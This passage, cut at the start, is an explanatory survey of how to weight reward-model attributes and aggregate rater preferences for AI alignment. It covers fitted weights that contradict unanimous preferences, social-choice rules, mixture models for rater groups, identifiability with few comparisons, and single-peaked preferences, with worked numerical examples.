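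| A network varies them by prompt | Usually that of the raters whose preferences trained it |
| Each user chooses | The user's |
| The developer averages raters' stated weights | All raters', with extreme answers having the most influence |
| The developer takes the median of each stated weight | That of the middle rater on each attribute |

Fixing the weights is the simplest method, but it gives developers less control than they might expect. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on length. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the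 share clearly rose only at 0.25.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 10% of the time within the length limit and 30% of the time when it goes over. If a correct answer earns 1 and staying within the limit earns w, short answers earn 0.1 + w on average and long ones earn 0.3. Short answers earn more whenever w is above 0.2, so lowering w from 1 to 0.5 doesn't change which kind earns more. The model gets the length reward every time it keeps an answer short, while longer reasoning only sometimes produces a correct answer.

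Liu and colleagues changed the formula so that the length reward counted only if the answer was correct. In the same example, a short answer now earns 0.1 × (1 + w), so the long one earns more unless w is above 2. If the model solves an easy problem 90% of the time within the limit and 95% of the time beyond it, the short answer still earns more for any w above 0.06. The new formula therefore relaxes the limit mainly on problems where extra reasoning helps.

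The results fit this explanation. With GDPO, the paper's own training method, and equal weights, the new formula raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. On MATH, an easier test, accuracy stayed at 93.9% and the share of overlong answers rose only from 0.1% to 1.4%. Changing the weight also had a steadier effect under the new formula. The experiment shows that the way attributes combine can matter more than their weights, but its rewards came from automatic checks, so human ratings might behave differently.

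Developers often tune weights to a benchmark. For a system that summarises several documents, *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) first makes each reward's weight inversely proportional to its standard deviation. It then doubles the weight on covering the right topics, a factor chosen for its performance on a development set. Choosing the factor this way favours whatever the development set measures.

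The best weights can also differ between benchmarks. *MatrixReward* (2026) scores open-ended responses against a list of criteria and compares several ways of combining its two sets of weights on four benchmarks.

| Way of combining the two sets of weights | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Multiplying them | 59.98 |
| Adding them, with a share of 0.1 for one set | 61.47 |
| Adding them, with a share of 0.5 for that set | 62.04 |
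| A combination that varies between groups | 63.02 |

The share of 0.1 had the worst average of the additive mixtures, but it beat every other method on one of the four benchmarks. A developer who used only that benchmark would have chosen different weights. The paper calls the combined weighting sensitive to its parameters and says no theory explains which fixed values to use.

An algorithm can also adjust the weights during training. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), objectives that have more influence on the model's updates gain weight over time. The final weights depend on the starting weights and on how training went. Nobody has judged that the objectives with more influence deserve more weight, so someone needs to check separately that people want the result.

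If users choose the weights, one can get short answers and another thorough ones, without a vote to choose between them. This works well for length and tone but less well for safety, because a user who sets the safety weight to zero may put other people at risk. Most users will leave the settings alone, so the developer's defaults still matter.

Asking raters for their weights seems more democratic, but their answers depend on what they are asked. If the average importance ratings from the PRISM survey are rescaled to add up to 100%, the weights range from 10% for reflecting the user's values to 16% for being helpful. Factual accuracy also gets 16%, and creativity gets 13%. With these weights, a response that scores 4 points higher on creativity and 3 points lower on factual accuracy would win if the other scores were equal. Few participants probably intended that when they set each slider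 separately.

A developer who has asked raters about trade-offs still has to combine their answers. With two attributes that everyone wants, the median weight reproduces the majority ranking. With three or more, there may be no median rater, and raters can shift the average by exaggerating their weights. Whichever rule the developer uses, the result will go against some raters' preferences.

### Fitting the weights to overall preferences

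Instead of asking about weights, the developer can fit them to raters' overall choices, as in the conjoint analysis described earlier. The developer can also add a gating network, which computes a separate set of weights for each prompt. Warmth might then count for more in a message of condolence than in a tax calculation.

Overall preferences can also shape the attribute scores themselves. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a reward model with one output for each attribute and another for overall preference. All the outputs share an internal representation of the response, so training on overall preferences can change the features the model uses to score accuracy or tone.

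Fitting one set of weights to raters' pooled choices between whole responses brings back the problem that splitting the feedback was meant to avoid, because those choices may contain majority cycles when raters disagree. Fitting separate weights for each rater would avoid pooling, but the developer would still have to combine them to train a single model.

Pooling can even produce weights that rank one response above another that every rater prefers. Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen in their linear social choice model when the reward is fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss or many other convex losses. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the proof but say that the proof works once that value is corrected.

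The proof uses six responses, but four are enough. Suppose P, Q, R and S answer the same question, and three raters agree on each response's scores. Two of them put a weight of 0.9 on completeness and 0.1 on brevity, and the third does the reverse. Q has the same content as P in fewer words, so all three prefer Q to P.

| | Completeness | Brevity | Total for raters 1 and 2 | Total for rater 3 | Fitted score |
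|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 9 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 0.00 |
| Q | 2 | 10 | 2.8 | 9.2 | −0.05 |
| R | 3 | 5 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 0.28 |
| S | 9 | 4 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.80 |

The last column comes from fitting a weighted sum to all the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry loss and setting P's score to zero. The fitted weights are about 0.078 on completeness and −0.051 on brevity. The reward therefore penalises brevity, even though every rater wants it, and ranks P above Q. Weights of 0.9 on completeness and 0.1 on brevity would have matched the majority on every pair, including ranking Q above P.

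Brevity gets a negative weight because of the sizes of the majorities. Raters prefer R to P by two votes to one, and S to R by the same margin. But R is only one point more complete than P, while S is six points more complete than R. A weight on completeness alone would therefore predict a much larger majority for S over R than for R over P. Since R is much less brief than P, a small penalty for brevity brings the two predictions closer. It makes the prediction for P and Q worse, but that is only one of six pairs.

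Halpern and colleagues explain the general problem similarly. The loss depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, and the same few weights determine all the gaps. A better fit to the comparisons that dominate the data can therefore reverse the order of two responses that everyone ranks the same way. This could not happen if each response had its own score, as in the earlier result about the Borda count.

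When the attributes are readable, a developer can prevent this mistake by requiring a small positive weight on any attribute that everyone wants. But in many reward models, the features are hundreds of internal numbers with no obvious meaning. Nobody knows which of them should have positive weights, so the developer can't use this safeguard.

### Rules that respect unanimous preferences

One possible remedy is to train on the majority's choice for each pair instead of on every rater's choice. Ge and colleagues show that this reproduces the majority ranking whenever some set of weights can. But this method can still contradict a unanimous preference, because majority labels don't show which votes were unanimous. Ge et al. prove that no linear rule based only on majority labels can always respect unanimity.

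Their own rule, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, counts the majority contests each response wins, as the ordinary Copeland rule does, but requires the ranking to respect every unanimous preference. It gives first place to the response with the most wins among those that some set of weights can put first while meeting this requirement. It then fills second place in the same way, keeping the first choice fixed, and continues down the list. In the example, S wins three contests, R two, Q one and P none. Weights exist that give this order, so the rule returns S, R, Q, P.

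The rule also reproduces the majority ranking whenever possible, and it always puts a response first if a majority ranks it first. However, it assumes that each rater's ranking follows from some set of weights. If raters care about something outside the listed features, there may be no set of weights that respects all their unanimous preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the rule then returns nothing.

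Even a correct ranking does not fully determine the weights. Any weight on completeness between 0.83 and 1 gives the order S, R, Q, P. But if the model later writes two new responses that score (4, 9) and (5, 2), the first ranks higher at a weight of 0.85 and the second at 0.95. The raters' rankings of the original four responses cannot show which weight is right.

A more flexible reward doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that a fitted reward can still contradict unanimous preferences if it is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and limited parameters. Their counterexample for polynomials of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, or 14 for degree 3. A developer could avoid each counterexample with a more complex reward, but a larger set of responses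 would then cause the same failure.

Their result also applies when the voters are principles instead of people. Suppose one AI judge compares responses for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and the developer pools both sets of labels to train one reward. A response that is more helpful and less harmful than another can then get the lower score. Splitting feedback by attribute doesn't prevent this if the developer then pools the labels in the same loss.

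Hollender and Kraiczy suggest changing the data instead of the loss. Each comparison has a direction, the mix of attributes on which the two responses differ, and a length, how far apart they are. In the example with four responses, P and Q are one point apart, while the other pairs are between 4 and 9 points apart and all set completeness against brevity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a fitted weighted sum respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, as long as the raters don't all have the same relative weights. Covering the directions evenly is not enough if the lengths vary.

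A developer can equalise the lengths by calculation, but covering every direction may require new comparisons. With hundreds of features, completely even coverage is unrealistic. The result is still useful for deciding what feedback to collect. A dataset should include pairs that differ on only one attribute, like P and Q, because they show most clearly whether raters want more of it.

Even uniform data doesn't guarantee the majority ranking, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether that ranking should be guaranteed. If 51% of raters want one set of weights and 49% want another, majority consistency requires the first set, but a small shift in opinion would require the second. A developer may prefer weights in between, even if they sometimes overrule a majority.

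### Measuring what the attributes leave out

Nasipuri and colleagues let the reward differ from a weighted sum. They add an adjustment, called slack, to each response's score, and look for the smallest total slack that makes the scores agree with the unanimous and majority preferences. When they discard majority preferences to break a cycle, they keep all the unanimous ones.

Slack measures how far the raters' collective preferences are from any that a weighted sum of the features can produce. Suppose length is the only feature, and three responses have 100, 200 and 300 words. A weighted sum can rank them from shortest to longest or from longest to shortest, but it can't put the middle one first. If the majority ranks them 200, 300, 100, a positive weight on length correctly places the 300-word response above the 100-word one. The 200-word response then needs a bonus worth slightly more than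 100 words to reach first place, and that bonus is the slack. Adding squared length as a second feature would remove the need for the bonus, so a large slack can be a sign that an attribute is missing.

The amount of slack also depends on the minimum gap that Nasipuri and colleagues require between the scores of the two responses in each pair. A larger gap can require slack even when some weights give the correct order. The total slack is therefore useful for comparing sets of features under the same settings, but it means little by itself.

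A developer cannot use these adjustments for new responses, because each belongs to a response people have already ranked. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore added a penalty for every pair that the weighted sum ranks wrongly without the adjustments. They tested the resulting weights on the Habermas Machine data, using 500 of the five-person elections at a time. The features were 768 numbers that a language model produced for each statement.

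| Share of pairs that the weights reverse | Bradley–Terry | Method with slack and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 17.51% | 1.39% |
| Unanimous pairs | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majority pairs | 22.71% | 1.72% |

These figures show that ordinary fitting contradicts many majority preferences that a weighted sum of the same features could have matched. It contradicted unanimous preferences much less often, so the failure that Ge and colleagues proved possible was uncommon here. The comparison favours the new method, though, because that method directly targets the pairs counted in the table, while fitting with the Bradley–Terry loss also involves matching the size of each majority.

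The percentages come from the same elections the researchers used to find the weights. With 768 weights and 2,000 statements, a method can fit the existing rankings closely and still predict new ones poorly. A developer would need to know how often the weights reverse majorities on statements left out of the fitting. The method also treats a three-to-two vote like a four-to-one vote, and with only five people, some narrow majorities probably reflect chance.

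### When do the weights matter?

Developers have good reason to set weights openly, even if no method of choosing them is neutral. If a developer discloses that safety gets 40% and brevity 10%, anyone can object and ask for different numbers. People can't do that with 768 weights on unnamed features, or with a single score that hides every trade-off. For the published weights to be meaningful, the developer must also disclose each attribute's scale and spread and the formula that combines the attributes.

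When one response is best on every attribute, it wins under any positive weights. If the attributes are independent and there are no ties, this happens 25% of the time with two responses and three attributes. It happens 6% of the time with two responses and five attributes, or with four responses and three attributes. Positive correlations between attributes raise these figures, but by less among a good model's best responses.

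For the remaining cases, the developer can work out how much the weights would have to change to alter the result. In the earlier mortgage example, the paragraph wins whenever the weight on completeness is between 0.38 and 0.57. People who propose weights of 0.4 and 0.55 can therefore choose a response without settling on a weight, although they would still disagree about whether the full page or the two sentences should come second.

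With more attributes, people can agree on a range for each weight instead of an exact number. Suppose they accept any weights between 0.2 and 0.5 for completeness, warmth and brevity. The gap between two responses' totals changes linearly with the weights, so the developer only needs to check the six extreme combinations, which assign the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the attributes in every possible order. Each of the three drafts to the neighbour wins under two of them, so the choice depends entirely on the weights. If A's completeness score were 6 instead of 3, A would win under all six, and therefore under every set of weights in the range.

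The developer can run this check on a large sample of prompts and report how often the best response changes. The check should also cover choices that affect the weights indirectly, such as rescaling an attribute, removing one of two correlated attributes, or multiplying scores instead of adding them. People need to discuss the trade-off for prompts where the best response keeps changing. If raters already agree on the attribute scores for those prompts, collecting more ratings will not help.

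Rescoring existing responses doesn't show what a model will do after training with different weights. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, halving the weight on length would have changed many responses' total scores, yet the trained model exceeded the limit about as often as before. A full test requires training the model with several sets of weights and comparing the resulting behaviour. This is expensive, so a developer might use a smaller model first.

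## Can raters be sorted into groups with coherent preferences?

A majority cycle in a whole population may come from mixing groups that each have consistent preferences. If each person shares Ana's, Ben's or Cleo's ranking of the fever answers, sorting people by ranking into three groups removes the cycle, because everyone within a group agrees.

Two groups are enough to produce a cycle if raters sometimes choose against their usual ranking. Suppose 60% of raters tend to rank three responses A, C, B, and their choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The other 40% always rank them B, C, A.

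| Choice | Larger group | Smaller group | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 0% | 54% |
| B over C | 25% | 100% | 55% |
| C over A | 25% | 100% | 55% |

A separate set of scores describes each group well, but no set of scores can reproduce the pooled majorities, because they form a cycle. A developer who could tell the two groups apart could train an accurate reward model for each, but would then have to decide how to combine the two models.

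### Several rankings behind one model's choices

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this idea on the choices of language models. They had seven models with public weights compare pairs of items. The items were 50 jokes, 50 characters from the Moral Machine (a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit), 50 American cities to compare by population, and 50 isotopes to compare by half-life. Each model saw every pair many times, in four wordings and in both orders.

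If a model had a single ranking and added independent random noise to it, its choices would follow a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time would choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule by more than chance allows in nearly every combination of model and task, and fixing the wording and the order did not remove the violations. Choosing A over C only 60% of the time would break the rule without creating a cycle, but cycles did occur. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

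Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to each model's choices. For each comparison, the mixture draws one ranking at random, with fixed probabilities. The choice then follows the Bradley–Terry formula for that ranking, except that a share of choices are coin flips. To check that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise, they repeatedly left out a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

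They also fitted the mixture to people's answers to the Moral Machine. One ranking, which puts children and pregnant women ahead of executives and criminals, accounted for 59% of comparisons. Another, which puts doctors and executives ahead of children and pregnant women, accounted for 26%, and a third accounted for the remaining 15%. These are shares of comparisons, not of people, because the mixture draws a new ranking for every comparison, and the same person could contribute to all three. Sorting people into groups makes sense only if each person's choices mostly follow one ranking.

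The factual tasks are another reason for caution. Cities have only one correct order by population, yet four of the seven models needed at least two rankings. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third of the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. These separate rankings are stable mistakes rather than different values, and a coherent group of raters could likewise share a misconception.

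### How to form the groups

The simplest method is to define groups in advance by demographic categories such as age, country or political party. This works even for people who have not rated anything yet, but it assumes that people in the same category want similar things from a model.

A developer can instead cluster raters who vote alike. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* that this requires raters to have judged many of the same items, which is unusual in feedback data. A developer can avoid this requirement by using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to cluster raters by the content of the responses they chose.

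Sorensen and colleagues group raters using written descriptions of their values. A language model reads some of a rater's answers and writes a short description of the values that would explain them, and a second model uses this description to predict the rater's other answers. To form groups, the researchers searched 100 of these descriptions for the two, four or eight that gave the best predictions when each rater was assigned the one that fitted them most closely. Raters can therefore belong to the same group without having judged any of the same items.

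A mixture model learns the groups and their rewards together. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use this procedure:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with a different reward model for each.
2. For each rater, calculate how probable each reward model makes all of that rater's recorded choices, by multiplying the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the individual choices.
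3. Assign the rater to the group whose reward model gives the highest result.
4. Refit each reward model to the choices of the raters now in its group.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the groups settle.

Assigning a rater wholly to one group hides how uncertain the assignment is. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, therefore divide each rater between the groups. Rater i's share in group k is

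γ_ik = η_k P_ik / Σ_l η_l P_il,

where P_ik is the probability that group k's model gives to all of the rater's choices, and η_k is the current estimate of the group's size. Each group's model then learns from everyone's choices, weighted by these shares, and the group's new size is the average share across raters.

Suppose raters belong to two groups of equal size. The first group chooses a short answer over a long one 80% of the time, and the second 30%. A rater chooses the short answer twice and the long one once. The probability of these choices is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 in the first group and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 in the second, so the probability that she belongs to the first group is 0.128/0.191, or 67%. If she made twelve choices in the same proportions, this probability would be 94%.

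The procedure always returns as many groups as the developer asks for, whether or not raters fall into groups. If raters' favourite lengths are spread evenly between 50 and 400 words, asking for two groups will split them somewhere in the middle. Two raters just either side of the boundary will then have more in common with each other than with most of their own group. The result can also depend on the starting point. Chidambaram and colleagues start from an ordinary clustering and warn that the procedure can still reach a poor solution.

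Most of the evidence that these algorithms work comes from simulated raters. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 60 raters with two contrasting sets of preferences, and after the fourth round every rater was in the right group. The procedure can therefore find clearly separate groups when they exist, but this result doesn't show that real raters form such groups.

Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users from the results of opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. For each country, they took the best of the models their algorithm learned. Averaged over the four countries, these models predicted 73.5% of choices, compared with 73.0% for a single model trained on everyone and 74.0% for separate models trained on each country using the true labels. The true labels therefore added only one percentage point, and the algorithm achieved about half of that gain.

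### Coherent groups can come from random rankings

A developer who finds groups in which majority voting produces no cycles may have learned nothing about the raters. A group of one person is always coherent, and with three responses, the developer can split any population into two single-peaked groups (in which the responses fit on one line, as described earlier).

Raters can be split into those who rank A or B last and those who rank C last. Both groups pass the earlier test for single-peakedness, because nobody in the first ranks C last and nobody in the second ranks A or B last. In the original fever example, this puts Ben and Cleo in one group and Ana in the other.

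The groups can look convincing even if everyone ranked the responses at random. Suppose all six possible rankings are equally common. The first group then contains two-thirds of the raters, and 75% of them prefer C to A and 75% prefer C to B. In the second group, everyone prefers both A and B to C. A developer might conclude that some raters like C and others dislike it because they hold different values. But on the next prompt, raters within each group would agree with each other no more than raters grouped at random.

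Raters are harder to sort into single-peaked groups when they rank more responses and hold many different rankings. Only 2ⁿ⁻¹ rankings of n responses are single-peaked along a given line, so a population that holds every possible ranking needs at least n!/2ⁿ⁻¹ groups. This is 3 groups for four responses, 8 for five and 23 for six. But a small panel holds only a few of the possible rankings, so it may split easily into such groups by chance.

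Erdélyi, Lackner and Pfandler (2012), in *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*, measure how far a profile is from being single-peaked by the number of extra lines it needs. Finding this number can be hard. Elkind and colleagues report that deciding whether k groups are enough is NP-complete for every fixed k ≥ 3, so no known method is fast in all cases.

Sorting raters into two groups is easier. Yang (2020), in *On the Complexity of Constructive Control under Nearly Single-Peaked Preferences*, gives a method that runs in time polynomial in the size of the profile. Certain pairs of rankings, such as W, X, Y, Z and Z, X, Y, W, cannot fit on the same line, so raters who hold them must go into different groups. The method turns these requirements into a logic problem that computers solve quickly.

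A developer with unlimited computing power and the complete rankings these methods require would still learn only the smallest number of groups that fits the existing data. Several different ways of splitting the raters may produce that number.

### Testing whether the groups are real

A grouping is useful if it predicts judgments that the developer did not use to create it. To test this, the developer can group raters by their judgments on some prompts, then count majority cycles within each group on the remaining prompts. The developer can also assign new raters to groups based on a few of their judgments, then check whether each group's preferences predict its new raters' other judgments better than the whole population's preferences do.

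Group size alone affects the cycle rate, so the chosen groups need to be compared with random groups of the same size. If random groups have as few cycles as the chosen ones, sorting has not helped. This can happen because the groups are meaningless, or because the whole population already agrees well enough.

The developer can also shuffle the judgments on each prompt at random among the raters who gave them, then repeat the whole search. Shuffling preserves the vote totals on every prompt but removes any lasting difference between raters. Groups found in the shuffled data will still look coherent on the prompts used to find them, which shows how much coherence the search creates by itself. A real grouping should be clearly more coherent than these groups.

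### One comparison per rater is not enough

These tests require several judgments from each rater. If each rater makes only one comparison, even an unlimited number of raters may not reveal the groups. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with a population in which half of the raters have weights β on a response's features and the other half have the opposite weights, −β. Every comparison then splits 50–50, whatever β is. The data would look the same whether half of the raters loved long answers and half hated them, the raters were split over humour instead, or everyone was indifferent.

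Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, show what a second comparison adds. They represent each rater by a list of weights θ, scaled so that every rater's list has the same overall length. If the developer asks about differences q in random directions, and Q(q) is the share of raters who favour a difference, the average rater's weights are

θ̄ = (1/c) · E[Q(q) · q],

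where E is the average over all directions and c is a known constant. One comparison per rater is enough to calculate this. But the average is zero both for the population divided over length and for the one divided over humour, so it can't tell them apart.

With two comparisons per rater, the developer also learns which choices are made by the same rater. Suppose each comparison is between a long answer and a short one that differ only slightly in humour. In the population divided over length, anyone who chooses the long answer in one comparison will also choose the long answer in the other. In the population divided over humour, raters choose based on which answer is slightly funnier, so the same rater may choose the long answer in one comparison and the short answer in the other. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater identify the whole distribution of weights, not just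 its average and spread.

The result has demanding conditions. A rater's reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the developer must be able to produce a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. The proof also assumes unlimited data, although Ge and colleagues show that the number of raters needed to estimate the average or the spread well grows only polynomially with the number of features and the desired precision. The main version assumes that raters always choose the response they prefer, but the result also holds with Bradley–Terry noise.

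Knowing the distribution also doesn't tell us who belongs to which group. With two answers per rater, we might learn that 40% of people prefer long responses without learning which people do. According to Chidambaram and colleagues, recovering one rater's weights from that rater's comparisons requires at least as many different comparisons as there are features. For the Habermas Machine data, which used 768 features, each person would have to make at least 768 comparisons.

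Chidambaram and colleagues, building on a theorem from econometrics, show that a single choice among three responses from each rater can identify the distribution of weights. Suppose half of the raters like length and half dislike it, equally strongly, and the developer offers a short, a medium and a long answer. If moving one step in the preferred direction adds 2 points to a response's score, the medium answer gets only 12% of the choices, and the other two get 44% each. If everyone were indifferent, each answer would get a third. Two-way comparisons would split 50–50 in both cases, so they couldn't tell the two apart. The theorem requires the responses to vary enough in their features, and the developer must not show different kinds of responses to different kinds of raters.

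One experiment used simulated personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Three-way choices raised the accuracy of the models learned for the opposed pair from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both. Models trained with the true labels and much more data reached 76.0% and 77.3%. Three-way choices made the groups detectable in principle, but the algorithm still recovered them poorly from one choice per user.

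Asking how strongly raters prefer a response also helps. Ge and colleagues prove that one question per rater is enough if the answer shows whether the preference is stronger than a fixed threshold, and almost any threshold works. Halpern and colleagues mention that response time can also indicate how strong a preference is.

An even split can also come from raters who see no difference between the options but have to choose anyway. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes this explanation from lasting differences between raters, and notes that both can be true at once. Letting raters answer "no difference" would help separate the two explanations.

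The easiest improvement is to record which judgments come from the same person. Ge and colleagues note that datasets typically leave out rater identifiers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that even pairs of judgments linked to the same rater are useful, because a model can use them to estimate how often the same person would choose a response twice. Suppose a response wins half of its comparisons. If a rater would choose it both times in 25% of cases, raters seem to be choosing at random, but if the figure is 50%, half of them always choose it and the other half never do. Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual kinds of estimators cannot measure this difference from anonymous data.

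### What demographics and clusters explain

Sorensen and colleagues measured how much demographic categories, value descriptions and clusters each improved predictions of real ratings, compared with knowing nothing about the rater. They trained their prediction model on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. For each new rater, they used some of the answers to write a value description or choose a cluster, and the rest to check the predictions.

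On four datasets with more than 30,000 ratings each, the best descriptions of raters' values kept over 70% of the useful information in the past answers the language model used to write them. Demographics usually added little. The exception was OpinionQA, a US survey of political and social opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive. That is unsurprising for a political survey, and it doesn't suggest that party affiliation would predict nonpolitical preferences, such as whether someone prefers bulleted lists.

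Clusters worked very well on two of the large datasets. With only two clusters, the predictions kept 60% of the useful information on DICES, where raters judged the safety of chatbot conversations, and 51% on OpinionQA. With eight clusters, the predictions were about as good as with a separate description for every rater. Clusters were much less effective on the other two large datasets, one about hate speech and one about moral judgments, though they still kept at least 20% of the useful information. Sorensen and colleagues say that the search may have missed the best clusters, or that disagreement on these topics may be harder to divide into a few types.

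These percentages measure how much of the predictive information in a rater's past answers the clusters keep, not how much of the total variation in ratings they explain. If past answers predict little, keeping 60% of that information is still not much. In an important test, though, the clusters helped predict new raters' judgments of items that were not used to assign those raters to clusters. The study doesn't test whether majorities within a cluster are free of cycles. Its only dataset of preferences between chatbot responses, taken from PRISM, was too small for firm conclusions.

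A grouping also may not carry over from one kind of prompt to another. In Chawla and colleagues' study of language models, Gemma 4 31B followed a single ranking on the moral dilemmas but about three on the jokes. People who agree about hate speech may similarly disagree about how long an answer should be. A developer may therefore need different groups for different kinds of prompts, which leaves less data for each group.

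Other studies also find limited demographic differences. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), gender, education and cultural region were the factors most consistently related to what people valued, but the associations were small. People with graduate or professional degrees were somewhat more likely to ask for truthfulness and less likely to ask for politeness. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) found that people preferred responses revised to reduce risk 66.8% of the time, with no significant evidence that location, language or experience changed this overall preference. The lack of significant evidence doesn't prove that the groups agree, because a study can miss differences if they are small or if some groups have few members.

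Sorting raters by one demographic category can also miss differences that depend on a combination of categories. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) examined how often different groups of Americans called a comparison between models a tie. The separate effects of age and political affiliation explained nearly all of the variation between groups, and their interaction explained the remaining 7%. For age and ethnicity, the interaction explained 41%, so the effect of age differed considerably between ethnic groups. These figures describe group averages and don't show how well demographics predict one person's ratings.

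Grouping raters by their past judgments is better supported than grouping them by demographics as a way to get coherent preferences. Demographic groups are still useful for checking whether a model serves some communities worse than others.

### Nearly single-peaked preferences and deliberation

A developer may not need to sort raters, because majority voting can be consistent even when a few raters' rankings do not fit the common line. Suppose the fever answers are ordered by length, with the paragraph (B) in the middle, and a share m of raters rank B last. In a cycle where A beats B and C beats A, any rater in both of these majorities ranks the answers C, A, B. The two majorities therefore overlap by at most m and add up to at most 1 + m, so the smaller one is at most (1 + m)/2. The same limit applies to a cycle in the other direction.

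If 10% of raters put the paragraph last, any cycle must therefore include a majority of 55% or less. If a third do, the limit is two-thirds, which is the majority in the original example. So when preferences are nearly single-peaked, a cycle requires at least one close vote. This helps explain why, as the political scientist Richard Niemi showed in 1969, cycles become less likely as the share of voters who fit a common line increases, even if some voters still don't fit it.

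Discussion may increase that share. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean studied deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced information, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts. In 2013, they reported that the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line tended to be higher after the discussion than before, especially on issues that had received little public attention. The share could rise without participants agreeing on the best option, as long as more of them saw the issue as a choice along the same line.

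Discussion might lead raters to judge the fever answers mainly by length. Cleo, who wants the full page, might then prefer the paragraph to the two sentences because it is closer to that length. That change alone would remove the cycle, although she and Ana would still disagree about the best answer.

Discussion could also have the opposite effect by drawing attention to further attributes, such as warmth or the risk of alarming the reader. It takes much longer than clicking on a response, and confident participants may pressure others into agreeing. The preferences of raters who have discussed a prompt may also differ from those of users who have not. A developer could run a small test in which some panels discuss a set of prompts before ranking the responses and others rank them without discussion, then compare how often each kind of panel produces a cycle.

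## How should the preferences of several rater groups be combined?

Majority voting can rank options consistently within every group but still produce a cycle when the groups are combined. Suppose one group has five raters and another has two.

| Group | Number of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | A, B, C |
| First | 3 | B, C, A |
| Second | 2 | C, A, B |

Nobody in the first group of five raters ranks B last, so the group's preferences are single-peaked, and its majority ranking is B, C, A. The two raters in the second group agree completely. But among all seven raters, A beats B by 4 to 3, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 2. Liu and colleagues show that no single reward model can represent such a cycle.

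If a majority of every group prefers X to Y, a majority of all raters does too, as long as each rater belongs to only one group. A response that is the Condorcet winner in every group is therefore the Condorcet winner in the whole population, whatever the groups' sizes. In the example, the two groups agree only that C is better than A, so the developer still has to decide where to rank B.

### Groups as voters

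A developer could reduce each group to its majority ranking and then combine the rankings. Each group then acts as a single voter, so Arrow's theorem applies to the groups. If three equal groups hold Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's rankings respectively, majority voting among the groups produces the original cycle again. If there are only two groups and the developer weights them by size, the larger group wins every vote, which makes it a dictator in Arrow's sense. In the example with seven raters, this weighting produces the ranking B, C, A, although four of the seven prefer A to B.

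If each group has one vote, a majority of groups can also overrule a majority of raters. Suppose nine raters form three groups of three, and response X has two supporters in the first group, two in the second and none in the third. X wins two of the three groups with the support of four of the nine raters. With many large groups of equal size, a response can win with the support of little more than a quarter of the raters, because it needs just over half of the members in just over half of the groups.

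The outcome also depends on how raters are divided into groups. If three of X's four supporters were in the same group, X would win that group and lose the other two. Clustering tends to concentrate supporters like this because it puts like-minded raters together. A faction with half of all raters may end up in one cluster, which gets one vote, the same as a cluster a tenth of its size.

### Three rules, three winners

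Using scores can avoid Arrow's theorem for groups, as it can for attributes, if a point means the same in every group. Suppose it does, and three groups value three responses as follows.

| Group | Share of raters | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 60% | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Medium | 25% | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Small | 15% | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Three common rules each choose a different response.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Winner |
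|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by group size | 6.55 | 5.00 | 6.40 | X |
| Average with equal weight per group | 4.33 | 5.00 | 6.00 | Z |
| Score of the worst-off group | 1 | 5 | 2 | Y |

The rules "encode different normative priorities" (*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, 2026), so more data about the groups' preferences would not settle which rule is right.

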